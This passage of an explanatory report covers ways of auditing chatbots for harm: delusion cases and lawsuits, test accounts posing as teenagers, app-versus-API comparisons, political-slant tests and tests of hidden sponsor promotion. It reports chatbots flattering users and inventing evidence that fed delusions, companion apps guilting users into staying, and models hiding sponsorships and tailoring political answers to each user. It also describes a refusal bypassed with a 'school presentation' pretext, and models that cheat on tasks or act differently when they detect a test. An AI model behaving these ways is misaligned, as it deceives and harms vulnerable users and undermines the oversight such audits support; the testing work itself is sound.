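Gruber compared the Torres article to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film known for its exaggerated warnings about cannabis. The numbers partly support this scepticism. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the Times reported its nearly 50 cases. If only one in 10,000 had a psychotic episode in a year for unrelated reasons, that would be 80,000 people, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT about it. A count of 50 therefore can't show that ChatGPT increased the number of psychotic episodes. Altman has said that the serious problems affect a very small percentage of users, who are in mentally fragile states.

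The count can't show that the problem is rare either, because reporters found only the people who reached them. A few well-documented cases can still show how the harm can happen. In Brooks's transcript, the model praised him, invented evidence when he asked for proof, and reassured him when he doubted it. Engineers can try to correct that behaviour, and testers can try to reproduce it, without knowing how many other people it has affected. Estimating a rate requires a sample that doesn't depend on who comes forward, such as the company's own logs. OpenAI has since published figures from its logs.

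A rate would not fully answer Gruber's objection that ChatGPT had only worsened an existing illness, but a product can do serious harm by worsening one. Taylor had lived with his diagnoses and used ChatGPT for years before the crisis that killed him, and a chatbot that told him Juliet was fictional might have prevented it. Many others may be at similar risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

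### Company changes and lawsuits

The press cases had practical effects sooner than the research did. In the week the Brooks article appeared, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Raine's parents sued later that month, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It later searched conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm and offered alerts to parents. As with Replika, attached users complained about losing what they liked. Some found the safer model cold and felt that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon let customers choose a friendlier personality.

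The Associated Press (2025) reported in *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* that two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. State attorneys general wrote to AI companies about such harms in December. A user with bipolar disorder sued in 2026, and *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the case as reportedly the first to focus on disabled people. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* on another suit, which concerns an Alabama woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her religious delusions.

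In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives parents. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that reporters can't get, but they cover an even narrower range of cases than newspapers do, because few harms are serious enough to interest a lawyer.

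The Human Line Project has grown to about 400 members, including users, relatives and friends. Brisson said that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah. The report also described a recent rise in cases involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Most press coverage of delusions and most known lawsuits over them have concerned ChatGPT, whose safeguards do not protect people who use a competitor's product.

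## Test accounts that imitate vulnerable users

Reporters learned of most delusion cases only after the user had recovered or died. A tester can look for similar harms without waiting for a victim by opening an account, posing as someone a chatbot might harm, and recording its replies. Researchers call the account a test account and the invented user a persona. Advocacy groups have mostly used this method to check protections for teenagers, whose parents do not normally see their chatbot conversations.

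### How such a test works

A persona has an age, a history and a problem. A careful tester also creates a matched control, a second persona who differs in only one respect. For a 13-year-old who asks for a crash diet, the control could be a 30-year-old who asks for the same diet.

Paired test personas can easily differ in more than the trait being tested. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had used to test models for bias. Each tweet had a "translation" into standard English, but the translators had also made the tone more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. A model that responded worse to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues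 generated closer matches and sent them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects, and the gap widened when the prompts contained typos.

The tester then opens an account in the chat interface and enters the persona's age, since a teenager's account may have protections that an adult's lacks. Doing this may break the company's rules. The account should have no history except what the tester has planned, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations.

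Some testers follow a fixed script. This keeps the runs comparable, but the next scripted line may make no sense if the chatbot says something unexpected. Others improvise in character or have a language model do it, which is more realistic, but then the persona's behavior varies between runs as well as the chatbot's.

Testers need to repeat each conversation because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. One bad reply shows that the chatbot can produce it, but not how often it does. Graders then score the replies, ideally without knowing which persona received each one or which version of the product produced it. At least two people should grade the same replies independently so that testers can report how well the graders agree. If the graders often disagree, the testers may not have defined the harm clearly enough to count it.

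### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The largest published test of this kind on ChatGPT's protections for teenagers is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, released in October 2026. OpenAI had announced the protections, also called ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August, for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The report's testers, at Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media, had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT from teenagers' accounts, and they ran the same prompts again after the launch. The report covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after.

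Before the crisis test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and flagged 201 that called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these from parent-linked accounts for invented 13-year-olds. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its replies to the flagged prompts before the launch and 23% after. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, while advice to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

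Many of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It refused sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. When a persona with an eating disorder asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT refused to give one and urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis advice sound.

Some of the failures would probably not have bothered a teenager. OpenAI had said that the teen mode should not encourage emotional dependence. But when a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me", an answer that a lonely 13-year-old might give a thumbs-up.

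In another conversation, after a tester posing as a teenager described four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted with a prompt to choose which of two responses she preferred. A real teenager's choice in that state would have become part of OpenAI's evidence about what users like.

### How firm the fall in hotline referrals is

The fall from 33% to 23% could be partly chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a tester needs this many independent replies in each period:

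n = 7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.10² ≈ 312

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the formula for comparing averages. With 201 replies per period, the test had only about a 61% chance of detecting such a fall, but it did detect one. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one to 19 percentage points. So hotline referrals probably became less common for these prompts, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The rise in advice to talk to a trusted adult is about equally well supported.

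That calculation treats every reply as independent, although replies from the same account or conversation tend to resemble each other. If a tester collects 20 replies from each account and the correlation between replies from one account is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 905 replies from some 46 accounts per period. The Institute describes using one linked 13-year-old's account for weeks of crisis prompts before the launch and a different one afterwards. If most of the 201 replies in each period came from a single account, the comparison could partly reflect a difference between the two accounts.

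The average also hides much larger changes in both directions:

| Topic of the flagged prompt | Hotline named before launch | Hotline named after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The result for depression, a fall from 63% to 3%, is more convincing than the overall one because about a dozen independent replies per period would be enough to detect a change that large. The overall figure depends on how many prompts each topic had. With more prompts about drugs and fewer about depression, the same product would have appeared to improve.

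It is also unclear whether the teen mode caused the changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The Institute could have checked by sending the same crisis prompts from adult accounts in both periods, since adults would have got any new model but not the teen mode. Replies also became about half as long after the launch, which left less room for a phone number. The Institute did not calculate how well its graders agreed. This omission matters little for hotlines, which are easy to spot, but more for judgments such as whether a reply implied feelings.

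*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which has data from far more conversations, says its data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers mention a crisis, even if the share of crisis replies that include a hotline falls. An outsider would need OpenAI's logs to check.

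None of this affects the Youth AI Safety Institute's overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk". The Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT offered a resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical service) in 77% of flagged replies before the launch and 74% after it, so it missed the threshold both times.

### The alerts that did not arrive

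OpenAI also promised to alert parents when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four personas, aged 13 to 17, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder within the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

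The wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. One account produced two alerts over 990 prompts before the launch, one of them three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. Another produced two over 450 prompts after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected the first time she mentioned a crisis.

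OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling the Associated Press that most of the testing may have "begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). OpenAI had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It also saw failures "well beyond that window", as Fowler writes for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

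The delay explains some of the missing alerts, but not those on accounts linked for longer. Excluding the recently linked accounts may leave only a few, and finding no alerts in a small sample is weak evidence that alerts are never sent. If 13 accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 21%, and with six accounts it could be 39%. Even at those rates, most parents would not be alerted after an explicit disclosure, so the warning to parents still holds.

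The Institute's explanation about history is less certain. The new accounts were free, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid, had been linked for longer and had sent hundreds more prompts, which gave the system many more chances to send an alert. In a matched test, testers would link a set of identical accounts, wait a day, use half for a few weeks of sensitive conversations and the other half for a few weeks of homework, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

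Timing also affected the test of age prediction, which OpenAI uses to find teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen mode. According to Fried, OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test stopped too early to show that the prediction fails, but it showed that a child can spend at least a week without the full teen protections.

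Common Sense Media has a reason to be harsh, because it campaigns for children's safety, and a reason to be lenient, because it receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. OpenAI saw a draft of the report and could suggest factual corrections but could not change the findings.

### The app and the API give different results

Parental alerts and age prediction are features of the ChatGPT app, so a tester who used only the API, as most researchers do, could not have examined them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice between the app and the API matters, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

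The researchers sent each of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and home-made theories to GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the chat interface and the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but would not lead it there. Research assistants pasted every message into the chat interface by hand.

Two assistants then graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the table gives the average totals per reply.

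| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, chat interface | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, chat interface | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

An API test would have made GPT-4o look much more dangerous than it was in the chat interface people were using. GPT-5 looked slightly safer through the API than in the chat interface, though with 14 conversations per condition that difference could be chance. So researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. The two models ranked in the same order through the API as in the chat interface, but the API results greatly exaggerated the gap between them.

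OpenAI describes the API versions in this study as the ones behind ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues suggest several reasons why the API versions and the app could still behave differently, including hidden instructions, safety filters and a system in the app that passes sensitive conversations to another model. Their chat tests also didn't cover the effects of memory, because they used temporary chats, which don't draw on it.

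The date of a test mattered even more. An earlier benchmark ran the same 14 openings on GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, and negative behaviour outweighed positive by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar margin. GPT-4o's API results barely changed between the two dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably did not cause the reversal. The researchers used an API name that points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently running, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name.

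A test run only through the API can show that a model was capable of a harmful reply on the day of the test, but it is poor evidence of how often people using the app get such replies, then or later. Researchers could use the API for large samples if they also ran a smaller set of the same conversations in the app, published the dates of both tests and repeated them regularly.

The length of a conversation affects the results too. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. Their averages in the chat interface were similar, but a test that sent only an opening message would have favoured GPT-4o, while someone who kept talking would have been better off with GPT-5.

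The two assistants who did the grading agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.73 for whether a reply suggested outside help, but only 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice. The main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used, so the disagreement does not overturn the comparison between the app and the API. But it is a problem for detecting unreported harms, because users are likely to miss flattery that one trained grader notices and another does not.

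### Whether testers provoke the failures

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as three 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. Its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* says that one persona got advice on "safely" hurting herself within two minutes, another got a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes, and ChatGPT wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes. Companies and sceptics can object that testers look for bad replies and push until they get them.

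ChatGPT refused some of these requests at first, but the researchers got round the refusals by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT also often shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports OpenAI's response that conversations can start out harmless and "shift into more sensitive territory".

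Test accounts don't measure how often real users encounter harm. A tester who spends 72 minutes trying to get a chatbot to write a suicide note does not learn how many teenagers receive one. In 2025, researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether, working with the Heat Initiative, posed as children on Character.AI and logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. That rate comes from adults testing the product, and ordinary children may have quite different conversations.

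CCDH got past the safeguard by saying its request was for a school presentation. This pretext required no technical skill, and a determined teenager could easily think of it, so the safeguard did not protect the children most likely to try to get around it. The test is good evidence that the safeguard was weak in 2025, regardless of how many children were affected.

The objection is much weaker when the system fails to respond. The Institute's testers disclosed crises explicitly, and if ChatGPT's alerts miss those, they will probably also miss a teenager who only hints. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where possible, and found that they missed warning signs of several conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, without testers having to trick them.

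Testers can also limit how much they provoke the chatbot. Kirgis and colleagues told their simulated user to follow the chatbot and not to lead it into pseudoscience. Testers could also use a control persona, who asks about the same subject without any sign of distress, to measure how much of the chatbot's behaviour depends on the pressure. Companies apparently find the method useful too. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

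### Letting AI play the user

Conducting conversations by hand limits the size of these studies. A full assessment can take weeks, writes Robbie Torney, who leads the Institute's testing (*Making AI safety evaluations smarter*). A language model can play hundreds of users at once. Morosini and colleagues used AI-run accounts on X to view more than 200,000 posts. Any oddities in how the model played a persona should have largely cancelled out when the researchers compared accounts with the same persona. A similar study of a chatbot could easily collect the 905 replies per period in the example above, although companies use rate limits to stop automated accounts.

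A larger sample doesn't help if the simulated user is unrealistic. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 went along with the story as the persona kept typing while saying he was calling a crisis line, then that he was in an ambulance, and then that he had reached the hospital.

The instructions given to an AI tester can also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, a second (the target) responds and a third grades the response. In one pairing of models, giving the tester transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised the target's average score for cheating on impossible tasks from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. A short summary of the earlier research was enough to produce most of the effect. They found no consistent effect on sycophancy. They tested coding assistants,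 so the exact figures may not apply to companion chatbots.

The target model had not changed between these runs, so a third party could have made it look safe or alarming by publishing only one of the two scores. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did, which gives testers another reason to make personas realistic.

### A persona cannot be harmed

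Test accounts measure what a chatbot writes to a certain kind of user, but not how its replies affect real users, because nobody behind even a realistic persona holds the beliefs that the chatbot might change. The tester who read "You don't have to stop talking to me" did not become more dependent on ChatGPT, and Kimi K2 did not come to believe a conspiracy theory. Torney concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

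Evidence of how a chatbot's replies affect real users matters more for subtle harms than for severe ones. Most people will accept that a chatbot should not write a suicide note for a 13-year-old, even without evidence of what a particular child did with it. They are less likely to agree that a friendly reply is harmful without evidence that it changes how people behave.

Researchers can get that evidence by testing the same replies on real people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes and found that about four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity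 or anger than enjoyment. The apps' replies alone would have shown an attempt to hold users' attention, and the experiments showed that this can work. The experiments did not show whether people who stay longer end up lonelier or worse off.

Test accounts are also limited by what the tester thinks to try. The Institute's psychiatrists knew which crises to write prompts about, and Kirgis and colleagues could script signs of mania after newspapers described users' delusions. Before those reports, few testers would have thought to pose as a healthy corporate recruiter who asks ChatGPT about pi.

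## Tests of chatbot answers for political slant and hidden promotion

Researchers asked a model from the Chinese company Alibaba about the death penalty and got an argument for abolition, on the grounds that executions leave no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence. A reader who sees only that answer may find it thoughtful. One answer also proves little about slant, since a balanced model could lean left on one question and right on the next. Testers therefore have to collect answers to many questions and check whether most lean the same way.

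Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for political slant in the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, using questions from an earlier Stanford study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 3% and both in 17%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Those shares correspond to 24, 1 and 5 answers out of 30. If one-sided answers were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 1 would occur less than twice in a million tests. Chance therefore does not explain the result, but a different set of questions might have produced a smaller lean.

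Fortune (2025) describes a far larger automated test that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 American campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

### Grok before and after its updates

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters recreated the older versions by sending the questions through the API with the system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that xAI had used at the time.

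FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version without the same system prompt instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that those instructions caused much of the slant in the public version.

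The Times also had evidence of intent. Musk had publicly promised to fix Grok after a user complained that an answer about political violence was too progressive, and xAI later instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Outsiders rarely have a company's old instructions, and without those they can compare versions only if somebody saved the answers at the time.

### Wording and answer format

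Early slant tests mostly used multiple-choice questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular one, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had pushed models to pick an answer. Without that push, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer.

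Small changes in wording also affected scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved its score by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test. When two models wrote free text instead of choosing an option, they reversed their position on about a third of the statements, always from agreement to disagreement. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably partly reflected a tendency to agree with any statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected both open and multiple-choice answers partly for this reason.

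Those models are long out of date, but the problem changed how researchers work. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 templates drawn from real requests for writing help to produce about 2.5 million prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and concluded that giving a model the Political Compass test once is unreliable, so testers should average over many wordings, formats and languages. Questionnaires are still in use. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish audit that had models take positions on statements from election candidate tests.

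The Post's test used open questions. Schaul asked each one five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable, but repeating a question does not show whether different wording would change the results. The test also limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. The limit cannot fully explain the one-sided answers, because Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post published its code, so others can rerun the test.

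### Who judges the answers

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more than 10,000 Americans in the Stanford study rated 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. Human ratings are good evidence of how answers come across, though a correct answer can also strike people as slanted. Large surveys are too expensive to repeat after every update.

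AI graders are much cheaper than human graders. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. GPT-5's grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

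However, models can agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge model that did the same with chatbot answers would report slant in balanced ones. Judges can also disagree. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only called the issue complex and did not do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4.

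### What counts as neutral

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a broader definition of bias. GPT-5 graded answers to about 500 prompts written from five political angles. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The table shows how much the results for OpenAI's own models depend on the definition.

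| Test | Judge | A neutral model | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford study | American adults | Seems unslanted to readers | Strongest perceived left lean of eight companies |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Avoids five listed faults | GPT-5's bias score about 30% below earlier models' |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Helps both sides equally well | GPT-5 even-handed in 89% of pairs |
| Schaul | A reporter | Gives arguments from both sides | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |

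These tests covered different versions of OpenAI's models, but their results could all be true of a single version. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still give only left-leaning arguments when asked an open question.

Giving both sides is not always right. In the Post's test, Gemini did so even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a policy that no other model defended. *IssueBench* notes that on some issues people would want a model to take a consistent stance. A third party therefore has to decide for each question whether the answer depends on evidence or values, and should publish those decisions before running the test. A result is also harder to interpret when it combines different faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit in which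 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure does not show how many were slanted.

Comparisons between companies depend less on the definition. Google's models did better than OpenAI's in the Stanford, Anthropic and Post tests, although the judges and definitions differed. People in the Stanford study saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, but in the Post's test xAI's Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Changes xAI made between the two tests may partly explain the difference.

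### Answers that change with the user

An average can hide slants that cancel out. If a chatbot scores 2 out of 10 on support for legal abortion when it talks to conservatives and 8 when it talks to liberals, its average is 5, the same as a chatbot that always gives a balanced answer.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether six models changed their political answers depending on the user's views, using 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, asked a political question and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards whatever view the user held. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else.

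Grok 3 moved towards liberal users on abortion and Grok 4.3 did not, but their average positions were about the same, so an average score would have missed the difference. The Post switched personalisation off in its test, so it could not have found differences of this kind. Timoneda's audit is also limited, because it tested the commercial models through the API and not through the apps.

### Sponsored flights

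Hidden promotion is harder to test for than political slant because outsiders usually do not know who is paying. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a travel site whose system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the result.

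Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%). Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference, which is some evidence that these results don't depend on wording, as results in slant tests can.

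In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a fact-checker who read these answers one at a time would have found no errors.

### Repeating the flight test

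Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the only two of the original 23 they retested. Their first attempt went badly wrong in three ways, none of which produced an error message:

- The AI judge used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so sponsored recommendations appeared to occur 4.7% of the time when the original results implied about 65%.
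- Some models' answers arrived in a part of the output that the software did not read, so it saved blank replies.
- The judge read the models' private reasoning, which mentioned sponsors, and counted this as telling the user. Concealment appeared to be 3% when it should have been about 96%.

After the repairs, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. That figure still depends on the judge, since using two other AI judges on the same replies gave 65% and 71%. A third party who publishes a single alarming or reassuring percentage should therefore also publish the replies and the code.

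Maier and colleagues report that their statistical model for GPT-3.5 closely matches the original, with a baseline of 0.81 against 0.86. The match is doubtful because the two figures appear to be on different scales, though the general finding holds up better than the exact figure. Their 0.81 is a log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original baselines appear to be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which seldom favoured sponsors, has 0.00.

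When users asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table itself may not have caused the drop, because the request also told the model to choose on price. A plain instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well (2.4% for the open-weight models). Someone choosing a hotel or a doctor who cares about more than price has no equally simple rule to give the model.

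### Advertising in ChatGPT

Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions that favoured sponsors, so their results are not evidence that ChatGPT favours sponsors. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT's free version, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, and has promised that they will not alter the chatbot's replies. Maier and colleagues write that the advertisements reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. Many users suspect that they have seen paid placements in the replies themselves, but this is weak evidence because an unpaid recommendation can look the same.

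By October 2026, sites outside OpenAI also hosted libraries of ChatGPT advertisements. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how models rank ads, cites two of these libraries. Such a library can help show who advertises, but not whether the payments affect ChatGPT's other recommendations.

A third party could test OpenAI's promise by using free accounts to ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and by tracking rival brands that do not advertise. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of replies that recommend the brand would take about 1,090 independent replies in each period. The tester would have to use the app rather than the API.

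### From a measured tilt to an estimate of harm

A rough estimate of how far a slant moves the average user's opinion multiplies three terms:

average shift per user = size of tilt × number of exposures × effect per exposure

Suppose one-sided answers favour the left over the right by 40 percentage points, the average user reads ten political answers a year, and each one-sided answer moves opinion by a lasting 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. Opinion would then shift by 0.4 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.2 points a year. All three figures are invented, and the table adds an invented but plausible margin of error for each.

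| Term | Who can measure it | Could be wrong by a factor of | Uncertainty of the product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of tilt | Outsiders | 2 | 2 |
| Number of exposures | Mainly the company | 5 | 5.8 |
| Effect per exposure | Experimenters | 10 | 18 |

If the errors are independent, the combined factor F is given by ln F = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 10)²], so F is about 18. The shift could then be as small as 0.01 points, which hardly matters, or as large as 3.6 points, which could decide a close election. Measuring the tilt perfectly would only reduce the factor from 18 to about 17, so better slant audits do little to narrow the estimate of how much a chatbot changes opinion.

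Outsiders can survey people about how often they see slanted answers, but only the company can count those answers. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies are not about politics, so the share is higher among those that are. If one reply in 1,000 is political, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. If ChatGPT sent two billion replies a day, 0.01% would be 200,000 a day. The figure also depends on how OpenAI defines bias.

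The effect per exposure is the hardest term to estimate because most experiments measure deliberate persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Americans whose economic misconceptions ChatGPT tried to correct moved an average of 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale after three rounds of conversation. That is 30% of the scale, but it is a before-and-after difference with no comparison group that skipped the conversation. One ordinary answer presumably moves people far less. Ten answers may also have less than ten times the effect of one, and answers that flatter each user's existing views could push groups apart without changing the average.

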